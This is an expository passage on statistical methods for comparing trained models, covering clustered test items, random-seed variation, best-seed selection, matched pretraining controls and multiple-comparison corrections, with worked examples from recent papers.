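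For example, suppose a test set has 300 questions on 60 passages, five per passage, with an ICC of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 300 questions are equivalent to about 136 independent ones. With 20% of questions discordant, the smallest detectable gap rises from 7.2 to 10.7 points.

Large groups reduce the effective sample size more. If 300 images are 15 slices from each of 20 patients and the ICC is 0.5, the design effect is 8 and the effective sample size is about 38. With a standard deviation of 0.10 for the differences in Dice, the detectable difference is 4.6 points instead of 1.6. Adding slices from the same patients would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of groups divided by the ICC, which is 40 here. The researchers would need more patients.

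In a comparison of two models, the relevant ICC is that of the differences between their scores. It is often lower than the ICC of the scores themselves, because pairing cancels much of the difficulty that the models share. It won't be zero if one model is better at certain kinds of passage. In the mouse video that Williams analysed, each of the 176 combinations of a mouse and a clip contributes about 116 seconds. The effective sample size depends heavily on the ICC:

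| ICC | Design effect | Effective sample size of the 20,343 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.1 | about 9,500 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | about 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 58 | about 350 |
| 1 | 116 | 176 |

Even an ICC of 0.01, which would be easy to overlook, halves the effective sample size.

Williams calls his averaging within each combination conservative and suggests estimating the effective sample size instead, but averaging probably loses little here. If neighbouring seconds were only weakly related, the averages would be closer together, with a smaller standard error, so the analysis adjusts to the ICC without having to estimate it. The main drawback of averaging is that it gives small groups the same weight as large ones, which matters if the groups differ a lot in size.

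The *clustered standard error*, which Miller recommends for language-model evaluations, uses the individual item scores. Its square is the ordinary squared standard error plus a term for every pair of items in the same group. The term is positive when both scores are on the same side of the overall average and negative when they are on opposite sides. The confidence interval is therefore wider when items in the same group tend to succeed or fail together.

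This method needs a reasonable number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with up to 100 grouped questions in total, intervals from the clustered standard error were still too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage. With 20 patients, a safer approach is to average the differences within each patient and use a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, which makes the interval about 7% wider than a normal distribution would.

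## Repeated random seeds

Repeated training runs also produce grouped data, because every run is tested on the same items and all the scores from one run come from the same trained model. How much this grouping matters depends on how much the scores vary when only the seed changes.

### What a seed changes

An early experiment showed that seeds can greatly affect accuracy. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, Google's pretrained language model, 2,100 times, continuing its training on smaller data sets for particular tasks. They varied only two seeds. One set the random starting weights of the final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the model's parameters, and the other set the order of the training examples. On a task with 2,500 training examples, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy had a standard deviation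 of 6.9 points across runs, partly because some runs learned nothing useful. On a sentiment task with 67,000 examples, the standard deviation was 0.28 points. The two seeds contributed about equally to the spread.

Those runs all started from the same pretrained weights, so they couldn't show how much results vary by chance in pretraining. In *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty that discourages a language model from doing too much of its computation in the last layer. With each of ten seeds, they pretrained a model of 170 million parameters once with the penalty and once without, then averaged each model's scores on nine tasks.

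The ten ordinary models scored between 47.3 and 48.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.39. The penalty raised the average by 0.41 points, about one standard deviation, and helped with seven of the ten seeds. A team that tried only one seed could have measured a loss of 0.7 points (seed 123) or a gain of 1.1 (seed 888).

The spread also varies widely by task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the ordinary models scored from 51.1% to 61.4%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage, they all scored between 31.9% and 32.4%. BoolQ counts for a ninth of the average, but its standard deviation of 3.5 points is large enough to explain nearly all of the spread in the average. More than half of the penalty's average gain also comes from BoolQ, so the comparison depends largely on the noisiest task.

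Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReScraper*, trained a small model to turn raw web pages into clean text for pretraining. To test it, they pretrained a 400-million-parameter language model five times on its output and five times on text from an existing cleaner, UltraX. They averaged accuracy over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The mean score was 0.154 with the new cleaner (standard deviation 0.0039) and 0.142 with UltraX (standard deviation 0.0036). All five runs with the new cleaner scored higher than all five with UltraX.

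That is good evidence against UltraX, but UltraX wasn't the strongest competitor at this size. In the main results, which give one run per method, three other cleaners scored higher than UltraX, and the best of them was only 0.0069 behind the new cleaner. If single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.0037, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0053, so a lead of 0.0069 could easily be due to chance.

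Researchers measure the spread only on small models mainly because large ones take much more compute to pretrain. Yu and colleagues needed 26 GPU-hours to pretrain their 400-million-parameter model once and 740 for one with 2.8 billion. Shibata and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed for their largest model, which has 3.4 billion parameters. Over five seeds, the penalty raised the average score by 0.46, with a p-value of about 0.00001. But all five fine-tuning runs in each group appear to have started from a single pretrained model, so the p-value shows only that these two pretrained models differ after fine-tuning. The penalty might not help again if someone repeated the pretraining.

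The answers that a language model samples at random add noise too, as Miller's example in the previous section showed. Random sampling can also add noise before training starts, when a language model writes some of the training data. In *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), researchers trained new models on a mixture of real text and text written by a language model. They trained ten models per method, but the paper describes only one synthetic corpus for each method, so the spread among the ten doesn't show how the results would change with a newly sampled corpus.

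### Item part, run part and remainder

Suppose two training methods each have S runs, all tested on the same n items. Pairing the runs across the two methods gives a difference in score for each pair on every item. These n × S differences vary for three reasons.

- *The item part:* one method does consistently better on some items than on others, however often someone retrains it.
- *The run part:* some runs come out better or worse on all items.
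- *The remainder:* a particular run happens to get a particular item right or wrong.

The average difference contains n item effects, S run effects and n × S remainders, so its variance is

σ²(item)/n + σ²(run)/S + σ²(remainder)/(nS).

Only the last two terms shrink as S grows. The item part depends only on the number of items, so adding seeds doesn't reduce it. The difficulty that the two methods share doesn't appear in the formula because pairing cancels it.

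For an invented example with right-or-wrong scores, let the item part have a variance of 0.08 and the remainder 0.12. Together they correspond to about 20% discordant items in any pair of runs. Let each method's accuracy also vary by one point (one standard deviation) from run to run, which gives the difference between two runs a variance of 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002. The standard errors of the measured gap, in points of accuracy, are:

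| Runs per method | 200 items | 800 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Going from one run to five improves precision a lot, mostly by averaging out the residual variance, but going from five to ten hardly helps on 200 items. A single run on 800 items is slightly more precise than ten runs on 200.

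Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026), in *Stoicheia*, found a similar limit with a model that restores missing letters in ancient Greek inscriptions and papyri. When they fine-tuned it with three different seeds, the share of wrong characters varied by only 0.37 points. Across ten folds, each with its own test documents, the standard deviation of that share was 1.25 points on inscriptions and 1.05 on papyri. Part of the larger spread comes from the changing training documents, but even a perfect estimate of the seed effect would have left most of the uncertainty.

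### Four ways to analyse the same scores

With S runs per method, one approach is to average each run's scores over all items and compare the S averages of one method with the S averages of the other. The Mann-Whitney test, the Brunner-Munzel test and Welch's t-test (a t-test that allows the two groups different variances) can all make this comparison. The result generalises to new runs of both methods on the same test items, so this is the right analysis for a claim about training methods on a fixed benchmark. Yu and colleagues used it to compare their cleaner with UltraX.

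Pairing the runs by seed is optional and may not help. Shibata and colleagues paired their runs this way and reported a one-sided p-value of 0.034, which is 0.07 two-sided. The scores of the two models that shared a seed had a correlation of −0.4. With ten pairs, the negative correlation could be chance, but it gives no sign that sharing a seed made the scores more alike. A Mann-Whitney test that ignores the seeds gives U = 77 out of 100 and a two-sided p ≈ 0.04. The evidence for the penalty is therefore borderline, and whether it is significant at the 0.05 level depends on which reasonable test is used.

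**Averaging each item over the runs** gives one score per item for each method, and a paired test then compares the n pairs. The result generalises to new items, but only for the models already trained. The study of synthetic text used a version of this analysis, a paired bootstrap that resamples the test items but keeps the same ten runs. On a test of word formation, it found models trained on ordinary synthetic text significantly worse than the baseline, at 64.7% against 66.9%. The standard errors of the two averages were 1.7 and 2.5 points. The 2.2-point gap may well hold for these twenty models, but the bootstrap can't show whether it would persist if the models were retrained.

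**Pooling all the scores** of each method, n × S in total, into one test treats every score as a separate piece of evidence. This fails, for example, when the runs are identical. Copying a file of 200 scores five times adds no information, but it divides the standard error by √5, so a test at the 5% level gives false positives 38% of the time.

Real runs differ, so pooling does less damage than copying. In the invented example with 200 items, the variance formula and a normal approximation give these false positive rates for a pooled paired test at the 5% level:

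| Runs per method | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 7% | 17% | 24% | 37% |

More runs make the pooled test worse, because the apparent sample size grows while the number of items stays at 200. Even with a single run, the false positive rate is above 5%, because the test ignores variation between runs.

**Accounting for items and runs together.** Of the four analyses, only this one supports a claim about new runs on new items. The *two-way bootstrap* resamples both runs and items, then computes the gap from the scores of the sampled runs on the sampled items. Every sampled run must use the same sampled items, because drawing fresh items for each run would shrink the variance due to items as if each run had its own test set.

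The two-way bootstrap usually gives intervals that are somewhat too wide, because it counts the residual variance nearly three times. For 200 items and five runs, it gives a standard error of about 2.7 points instead of 2.4. With very few runs, it also understates the variance between runs, by a third when there are three, which narrows the intervals.

The standard error can also be calculated from the two simpler analyses. Its square is the squared standard error from the paired run averages plus the squared standard error from the item averages, minus the remainder's share, which is counted in both. In the example, this is 1.6 + 5.2 − 1.2 = 5.6 squared points, so the standard error is √5.6 ≈ 2.4 points. The remainder for each difference is the difference minus its item average and its run average, plus the overall average. The remainder's variance is the sum of the squared remainders divided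 by (n − 1)(S − 1), and its share is that variance divided by nS.

A *mixed model* does the same job with a regression that estimates the effect of the method together with a random effect for each item and each run. A logistic version suits right-or-wrong scores. Unlike the direct calculation, a mixed model can handle missing scores and unequal numbers of runs. The model must let the effect of the method vary from item to item. If it includes only a general difficulty for each item, it leaves out the item part, and its intervals are too narrow. Three to five runs also give only a rough estimate of the run part. The software may estimate it as zero, in which case the analysis becomes a test of the items alone.

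For 200 items and five runs per method, the example gives:

| Analysis | Units | Standard error it uses | False positives for a claim about new runs and new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run averages (paired t-test) | 5 | 1.3 points | 21% |
| Item averages | 200 | 2.3 points | 6% |
| Pooled scores | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 24% |
| Items and runs together | 200 and 5 | 2.4 points | about 5% |

The test on run averages keeps its 5% false positive rate for claims about the same 200 items, and the 21% rate applies only to claims that go beyond them. Testing the item averages works well here only because the runs differ so little. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 6.9 points, as in the sentence task that Dodge and colleagues studied, it would give false positives about 40% of the time. A team needs some evidence that the variation between runs is small before relying on the item averages alone.

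### A p-value of 10⁻²⁰ from 15 test images

Molnár, Szabó and Horváth (2025), in *Unintended Bias in 2D+ Image Segmentation and Its Effect on Attention Asymmetry*, studied networks that outline structures in electron-microscope images of thin slices of brain tissue. The networks receive three consecutive slices at once, in place of the red, green and blue channels of a photograph. Many such networks start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suspected that these weights carry over a preference for certain colours, making the network rely more on one outer slice than the other.

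They found this imbalance and largely removed it by copying the pretrained weights of one colour channel into all three. They also checked whether the pretraining was worth keeping, by comparing networks that started from ImageNet weights with networks that started from random ones. These are the Dice scores on SNEMI, their main data set:

| Network | ImageNet weights | Random weights | Gain in Dice points |
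|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ with ResNet18 | 0.933 | 0.930 | 0.4 |
| DeepLabV3+ with ResNet34 | 0.936 | 0.928 | 0.8 |
| DeepLabV3+ with ResNet50 | 0.937 | 0.926 | 1.2 |
| SegFormer with ResNet34 | 0.942 | 0.931 | 1.0 |
| U-Net with ResNet34 | 0.943 | 0.929 | 1.4 |

A Mann-Whitney test on the Dice scores gave p = 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰, with a Cliff's delta of 0.69 (a probability of superiority of about 0.85). But SNEMI has only 15 test images in this study. There are about 155 million ways to divide 30 scores into two groups of 15, so even if every score in one group was higher than every score in the other, the p-value could not fall below 2/155,117,520, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

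The test must therefore have used more than 15 scores per group. The study doesn't state how many, but the p-value and the effect size together reveal it. For two groups of n scores, U lies

delta × (n/2) × √(12/(2n + 1))

standard deviations from its expected value. A p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ corresponds to 9.3 standard deviations, and with a delta of 0.69 that requires about 120 scores per group. Eight trained networks scored on 15 images each would give exactly 120, but other combinations are possible.

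The pool may also mix different architectures, since the test follows a sentence about all the architectures and encoders in the study. The published standard errors also suggest this, because if each came from 120 roughly normally distributed scores, no single row of the table could produce a delta above about 0.56.

With the image as the unit, each image has one average score per group of networks. If the delta stayed at 0.69, a Mann-Whitney test on 15 against 15 scores would give p ≈ 0.001, but this is a rough figure because averaging over networks removes some noise and would probably raise the delta. A paired test suits the design better, since both groups outlined the same images. With 15 pairs, the smallest p-value a sign-flip test can give is 2/2¹⁵, or 0.00006.

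Even 15 may be too generous a count, because the images are slices from a series and neighbouring slices look alike.

Treating each architecture as one observation gives a different kind of evidence. ImageNet weights did better in all five rows, by 0.95 points on average. A paired t-test on the five gains gives p ≈ 0.006, while the sign-flip test gives 0.0625, the smallest p-value it can give with five pairs. These p-values aren't exact either, because the five networks share their test images and three of them share an architecture.

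ImageNet weights probably did help on these images, since the gain appears in every network. Pooling the runs lowers the p-value and ignoring the shared images raises it, as in the kidney-scan study, so 10⁻²⁰ isn't simply an exaggerated version of a correct p-value. The test assumes 240 independent images, which nobody collected. More runs would lower the p-value further without showing how the networks would perform on other tissue.

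### How low a p-value a few runs can reach

Using the run as the unit avoids the false precision of pooling, but it leaves very few observations. The smallest p-values that rank and permutation tests can give then become a practical limit:

| Runs per method | Mann-Whitney, separate runs | Sign-flip, paired runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
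| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

Pairing raises the smallest possible p-value because the sign-flip test can only reverse the sign of each difference, which gives 2⁵ = 32 arrangements for five pairs, whereas the Mann-Whitney test can divide the ten runs into two groups of five in 252 ways. Even with the Mann-Whitney test, five runs per method can give a significant result after Bonferroni correction for at most six comparisons.

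Cullhed and Thörn Cleland list the lowest possible p-value for each number of pairs and flag results that reach it. On all ten folds, their pretrained model made fewer character errors than a matched model with random starting weights, so the p-value was 0.00195, the lowest possible with ten pairs. A larger advantage could not have produced a smaller p-value, so the size of the gap, 5.6 points on inscriptions, is more informative. They test differences across items separately from differences across runs, using McNemar's test to compare two finished systems on the same 3,000 damaged passages.

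A t-test has no such minimum. Yu and colleagues report p < 0.001 for five runs against five, while the Mann-Whitney test gives 0.008, its minimum for that many runs, because the two groups don't overlap. The t-test gives a lower value because it assumes that run averages follow a bell curve, which five runs can't confirm. The assumption is reasonable when each average covers thousands of items and training is stable, but it fails badly when some runs collapse, as some of the BERT runs did.

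A test that can reach significance may still have low power. For 80% power at the 5% level, a t-test on run averages needs a true gap of about 3.1 run-to-run standard deviations with three runs per method, 2.0 with five and 1.3 with ten. For the nine-task average that Shibata and colleagues used, ten runs can reliably detect a gap of about 0.5 points, which is larger than the observed gain of 0.41.

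### Choosing the best seed

Dodge and colleagues also showed how much a team can gain by trying many seeds and keeping the best. Two earlier papers had reported about 70% accuracy for BERT on the sentence task. The best of 625 runs with the same method reached 77.3%. The researchers warned that comparisons based only on reported benchmark scores can mislead.

Reporting only the best of several runs raises the score by a predictable amount. If run averages follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the best of five runs would be about 0.004 above the average, a third of the 0.012 gap between the two cleaners. A team that compared its own best run with a competitor's only run would therefore gain a visible advantage without having a better model.

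Even for the chosen model, the gain is partly due to luck. A run can come first because it learned more or because its errors happen to miss the questions it was scored on, and only the first advantage carries over to new items. The sentence task had only 277 validation items, so some of the seven points probably came from luck with those items. Picking the best run on validation data and then scoring it once on a separate test set gives an unbiased estimate of its performance.

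Choosing a method's settings on a single seed has a similar effect. Shibata and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty by comparing several values on seed 777, and their main results for the small model come from the same seed. The gain there is 1.0 points, more than twice the 0.41 average over ten seeds in their appendix, which is the better estimate. On seed 777, the ordinary model scored 0.4 points below its average and the model with the penalty scored 0.2 above its own.

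Selection can also happen within a run. In the study of synthetic text, the researchers saved 16 versions of each model during training and, for each task and seed, reported the version that scored best on that same task. They call this an estimate of the best attainable performance. Their reference model was the strongest overall of ten baseline runs, but it uses the same version for every task and scores 57.5% on the word-formation test, compared with 66.9% for the average baseline run when its best version is picked for that test. The researchers select this way for both methods in a comparison, but picking the maximum favours the method whose scores fluctuate more.

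Keeping the best seed is sensible for someone who wants one good model to use. The claim is then about that finished model, and the tests on items from the earlier sections apply to it, provided that those items were not used to choose the seed. A claim that one training method is better than another needs the average and the spread over all the runs, with the same number of runs for each method.

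## Pretraining against training from scratch

A comparison with enough runs and test items can still be unfair. If the pretrained model is also larger, better tuned or closer to the end of its training than the other model, a small p-value shows that the results differ, but not that pretraining caused the difference. The usual remedy is a *matched control*, a model with the same architecture, training data and recipe that starts from random weights.

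### What a matched control isolates

Cullhed and Thörn Cleland, whose model restores damaged Greek texts, also trained it to parse Greek sentences, then trained other networks the same way. The score is the percentage of words for which the parser finds both the right governing word and the right grammatical relation. Their network scored 83.9 with pretraining and 71.0 from random weights. The older pretrained multilingual model mBERT scored only 67.0. Comparing mBERT with the random-weight network would make pretraining look harmful, but the two also differ in architecture.

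The training recipe can matter even more than the pretrained weights. An earlier study reported a parsing score of 53.4 for GreBERTa, a language model pretrained on ancient Greek. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland used the same weights with a different recipe and got 82.5.

In their controls, pretraining added 6.0 points of balanced accuracy over six seeds on marking vowels as long or short, but only 2.2 points on finding the metre of a verse (p = 0.0625). They explain that the metre follows largely from the spelling, which a network can learn from the task's own training data. Vowel length often isn't visible in the spelling, so the network must already have learned the word.

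In 2019, papers by Kaiming He and colleagues and by Maithra Raghu and colleagues reported that image models trained from random weights can sometimes perform nearly as well as pretrained ones (cited in Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026, *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*).

The right control depends on the claim. A team deciding whether to pretrain at all needs a control trained fully from random weights, while one deciding whether to add more pretraining to an existing model needs that model without the addition. Some studies freeze the pretrained network and train only a small classifier on its outputs. Their control is usually the same network with frozen random weights, which can't show how well the network would do if trained from scratch.

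### Training both arms to the end

A pretrained network starts much closer to a good solution than a randomly initialized one. If both stop at the same step, the randomly initialized network is often still improving, so part of the gap in their scores comes from its incomplete training.

Cullhed and Thörn Cleland measured this effect on the parsing task:

| Schedule | Pretrained | Random weights | Gap |
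|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.8 | 68.4 | 15.4 |
| 200 epochs for both | 83.9 | 71.0 | 12.9 |

At the end of the standard schedule, the randomly initialized network was still gaining about 1.1 points every ten epochs (passes through the training data). The longer schedule raised its score by 2.6 points and the pretrained network's by 0.1. About a sixth of the original gap therefore came from stopping training early.

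A significance test can't detect this bias, because early stopping inflates the gap in every run. More seeds would only make the gap look more certain. The shorter comparison still measures how much pretraining helps on a fixed training budget, which may be all a team with that budget needs to know.

If the selected checkpoint is the last one, training may have stopped too early. *Does fluid pretraining help neural networks learn optical waveguide modes* (2026) compared two networks pretrained on fluid problems with two that started from random weights, and stopped all four after 5,000 updates. The selected checkpoint was the last one in every run, so the errors were probably still falling. The 14-point advantage in field error at that point might shrink with longer training.

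*Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) trained its randomly initialized networks for longer than its pretrained ones. One of them, EfficientNet-B5, still reached only 88.0% accuracy from random weights, compared with 91.4% with pretraining. The standard deviations over three seeds were 0.1 and 0.2 points, so seed variation is unlikely to explain the gap.

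The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also needs to suit each arm. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) used a lower rate for networks pretrained on brain recordings than for randomly initialized ones, because a shared rate would leave the random networks undertrained and inflate the measured gain from pretraining.

They then compared six models with their randomly initialized counterparts on five data sets, and called a gain clear if it was more than twice its standard deviation over five seeds. Only 5 of the 30 gains were clear. With their definition of the standard deviation, a gain exactly at this limit has p ≈ 0.016 in a paired t-test, which is stricter than the usual 0.05 threshold, so some of the other 25 gains may also be real.

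Many training programs evaluate a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones. This can distort the comparison after a short training run, because the average still includes some of the starting weights. With a decay of 0.995, each step keeps 99.5% of the old average and mixes in 0.5% of the current weights. If the average begins at the starting weights, their share after n steps is 0.995ⁿ, which is 64% after 90 steps and 16% after 360.

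Lee and Kang (2026) found this problem in their own experiments, reported in *Weight Averaging at Small Budgets Confounds Formula-Labeled Pretraining in Microstructure-Property Regression*. They trained networks to predict the physical properties of materials from images, and compared ordinary ImageNet weights with weights they had pretrained further on synthetic images labelled with physics formulas.

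| Task | Error with ImageNet weights | Error with formula pretraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity, 400 labels, with averaging | 0.0133 | 0.0528 | 4.0 |
| Conductivity, 400 labels, without averaging | 0.0084 | 0.0119 | 1.4 |
| Stiffness, 100 labels, with averaging | 13.28 | 5.49 | 0.41 |
| Stiffness, 100 labels, without averaging | 5.55 | 4.58 | 0.83 |

The averaging exaggerated a loss from the extra pretraining on one task and a gain on the other. Neither arm in this study starts from random weights, but random weights are even further from a good solution, so the same setting would probably hurt a model trained from scratch more.

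Both arms also need equal tuning. When Cullhed and Thörn Cleland used the same settings for every network, their model led the best rival by 1.6 points in parsing. After they tuned the rival's learning rate, the lead fell to 0.9 points.

*EURO-5K* (Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues, 2026) compares BERT with Legal-BERT, a version pretrained on legal text, at finding reporting duties in European Union laws. Each model got 50 tuning trials. Legal-BERT scored 1.8 F1 points higher on 788 test sentences (p = 0.31 over five seeds), and the paper concludes that tuning lets the general model approach the specialised one. But the interval implied by the p-value runs from Legal-BERT being about 2 points worse to about 5.6 points better, so Legal-BERT may still have a useful advantage.

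The value of pretraining also depends on how much labelled data the task has. Koniaris and colleagues found that a language model pretrained on legal text reached nearly half of its final score with ten training examples, while general models struggled. Beyond about 2,000 examples, all their models scored about the same. In the stiffness task Lee and Kang studied, formula pretraining cut the error by 18% with 100 labels but by only 1.4% with 400.

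The benefit of pretraining also depends on how similar the pretraining data are to the task. *DiffEEG* (2026) reports that pretraining on brain recordings improved seizure detection by 0.028 in F1, but that a network trained from random weights did better on two tasks further from the pretraining data. A claim that pretraining helps should therefore include the task and the number of labelled examples.

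### One pretrained model or pretraining in general

When seeds vary only the fine-tuning, as they did for Shibata and colleagues' largest model, the results support a claim about one pretrained model. A claim about the pretraining method requires several pretraining runs, each counted as one observation.

In the waveguide study, the uncertainty across test cases is much smaller than the uncertainty across pairs of networks. The study reports a mean reduction in field error of 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 13.7 to 14.2, and notes that the interval describes the test cases for its two pairs of networks. The reduction was 18.0 points in one pair and 9.9 in the other. A t-interval that treats each pair as one observation runs from −38 to 66 points, because two observations give very little information about the spread. Pretraining helped in both pairs, but the narrow interval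 can't be used to predict the reduction in a third.

Lee and Kang repeated the pretraining itself to test a detail of their synthetic images. The conductivity benchmark shows certain parts of the material as bright, and their images had shown them as dark. They pretrained three networks with the benchmark's contrast and three with the reverse:

- matching contrast: errors of 0.0086, 0.0111 and 0.0118
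- reversed contrast: errors of 0.0119, 0.0120 and 0.0123

Every matching run beat every reversed run, but a Mann-Whitney test with three runs in each group gives p = 0.10, the lowest it can reach. The decision rule Lee and Kang set before the runs was also inconclusive, because the results overlapped on two of the three subsets of labels. One matching run gained a great deal and another was almost as bad as the reversed runs, so a team with a single run could have reported a large benefit or none.

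### Ten seeds and 150 comments

*BanglishDepYT* (Roy, Sharif and Islam, 2026) trains a classifier to find Bengali YouTube comments in which people express their own distress. It starts from SahajBERT, a language model that volunteers pretrained on Bengali Wikipedia and web text. One version of the model is pretrained further on 163,217 unlabelled YouTube comments and then fine-tuned on 700 labelled ones. The control goes straight to fine-tuning. Both versions start from a pretrained model, so the study measures the value of additional pretraining on similar text.

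Both arms used the same ten fine-tuning seeds and the same 150 test comments. The additional pretraining raised the mean F1 from 78.1 to 81.6, with a higher score on eight of the ten seeds. Roy and colleagues tested the difference across seeds with a paired t-test and used McNemar's test to compare the two models' answers on individual comments at seed 42.

| | Test over seeds | Test over comments |
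|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | the 150 comments | the two models from seed 42 |
| What varies by chance | the fine-tuning seed | the comments |
| Difference | 3.6 points of F1 | 5.3 points of accuracy |
| 95% interval | 1.8 to 5.3 | −1.3 to 11.9 |
| p-value | 0.0013 | 0.170 |

The second column is calculated from the counts. At seed 42, the model got 17 comments right only with the additional pretraining and 9 right only without it. The difference in accuracy is (17 − 9)/150 = 5.3 points. Its standard error is √(17 + 9 − 8²/150)/150, or 3.4 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. The published p-value matches the continuity-corrected form of the test, which tends to be too cautious. The mid-p form gives 0.12, which is still not significant.

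Both p-values are correct because they concern different kinds of repetition. If Roy and colleagues fine-tuned both arms again with ten new seeds and scored them on the same 150 comments, the arm with additional pretraining would almost certainly score higher again on average. The order might reverse if they kept the two models from seed 42 and collected 150 new comments. With 26 discordant comments out of 150, a test can reliably detect only gaps of about 9.5 points or more.

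Seed 42 also has the widest F1 gap of the ten seeds, 6.7 points, so McNemar's test at a typical seed would probably have given an even larger p-value.

A claim that the additional pretraining helps on new comments with new seeds has to account for variation from both the test items and the training runs, which the variance formula for repeated seeds combines. The runs contribute a standard error of 0.78 points to the average gain. The items' contribution depends on how much of the disagreement between the models persists across seeds (the formula's item part). The published totals don't show this share, but they are enough to calculate the items' contribution for any assumed share.

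If 40% of the item-level variance is lasting, as in the earlier invented example, the standard error of the average gain is about 2.3 points. The gain of 3.6 points then has p ≈ 0.12. It is significant at the 0.05 level only if the lasting share is below about a quarter. This calculation treats F1 and accuracy as interchangeable, which is only roughly true. The predictions of all twenty models on the 150 comments would settle the question without any new training.

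A larger test set would help more than additional seeds. At this rate of disagreement, detecting a gap of 3.6 points between one pair of models with 80% power would require about 1,100 comments. Roy and colleagues recommend several thousand and describe their result as preliminary.

The comparison has a flaw that neither test can detect. The 163,217 pretraining comments included the text of all 1,000 labelled comments, and so of the 150 test comments. The pretrained model never saw their labels, but it was trained to fill in missing words in the texts it was later scored on, while the control was not. The test comments make up less than 0.1% of the pretraining text, so the effect may be small, but nobody has measured it. Roy and colleagues disclose the overlap and say that the pretraining needs repeating without those comments. This would take little compute, since the original pretraining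 took 4.5 hours on one graphics card.

All ten fine-tuning runs in the first arm started from the same additional pretraining run, so the p-value of 0.0013 doesn't account for variation between pretraining runs.

### When each data set is one observation

Testing whether pretraining helps in general requires many data sets. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim compared seven publicly released models for classifying time series, such as recordings of movement or brain activity, on a standard archive of 30 data sets. The models were MOMENT in three sizes, Mantis in two versions, UniTS and NuTime.

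For each data set, the recordings were passed through the frozen pretrained network, and four simple classifiers were trained on the outputs. The same was done with five frozen, random-weight versions of the network. Averaging over the classifiers and random seeds gave each data set one score with pretrained weights and one with random weights. Six models had complete results on 26 data sets, and UniTS had them on 27.

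Each data set is then one observation, and Demšar explains that repeated training on it serves only to estimate its score well. The random-weight averages in the study have standard deviations of only 0.002 to 0.005 over the seeds, but Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim point out that these leave out the differences between data sets.

Pretraining raised the mean accuracy of all seven models, by 1.4 to 5.2 points. MOMENT-Small and MantisV2 had similar mean gains, but the signed-rank test was significant for MOMENT-Small and not for MantisV2, while the confidence interval for the mean gain excluded zero for MantisV2 and not for MOMENT-Small.

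The published scores for each data set explain why. The sign-test and t-test rows below come from recalculating with those scores.

| | MOMENT-Small | MantisV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the mean | −1.2 to 5.5 | 0.2 to 5.1 |
| Median gain | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Data sets won, tied, lost | 21, 1, 4 | 16, 0, 10 |
| Sign test | p ≈ 0.001 | p ≈ 0.33 |
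| Signed-rank test | p = 0.011 | p = 0.116 |
| Paired t-test | p ≈ 0.20 | p ≈ 0.06 |

Pretraining helped MOMENT-Small on 21 data sets, usually by a few points, but lowered its score by 22 points on HandMovementDirection and 19 on AtrialFibrillation. Without those two data sets, the mean gain would be 4.2 points instead of 2.3. The two losses lower the mean and increase its standard error, so the interval includes zero. In the signed-rank test, the largest loss gets the highest rank, 25, just above the rank of 24 for a gain of 21.5 points on another data set. The ranks of the many moderate gains add up to far more than that.

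MantisV2 shows the reverse. Three data sets, with gains of 18, 16 and 11 points, account for two-thirds of the total gain, and pretraining made the model worse on ten others. Those three gains raise the mean but have less influence on a test that uses ranks. The bootstrap interval excludes zero by only 0.2 points, and bootstrap intervals tend to be slightly too narrow with so few observations. A t-interval on the same 26 differences includes zero (−0.1 to 5.3).

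As with single items, the right test depends on the purpose. Someone who will apply a model to one new data set should look at the number of data sets won, where MOMENT-Small does better. Someone who cares about total accuracy over many data sets should look at the mean.

Demšar favours the signed-rank test for comparisons across data sets. He doubts that a point of accuracy means the same on a medical task as on a handwriting task, as averaging assumes. He also prefers methods that do well on many problems to methods whose excellent result on one offsets failures on the rest. Urbano and colleagues recommend the t-test instead, based on search-engine simulations, but all their items came from one kind of task with one score, where averaging is easier to defend.

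A large loss can also be mostly noise. AtrialFibrillation has only 15 test recordings, so one recording changes a classifier's accuracy by nearly 7 points. Using the data set as the unit of analysis partly accounts for this, because noisy scores increase the spread between data sets, which increases the standard error.

Some researchers try to remove noise by counting only the data sets on which the difference is significant. Demšar argues that this makes the count less reliable. If method A beat method B on all 1,000 data sets, but never significantly, the count would be zero to zero, even though nobody would believe that A had won every time by luck.

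### Holm's correction

With seven models and seven tests, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05/7 ≈ 0.007 for every test. *Holm's correction* gives the same protection but is less strict after the first step. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its cut-off and treats that test and all later ones as not significant.

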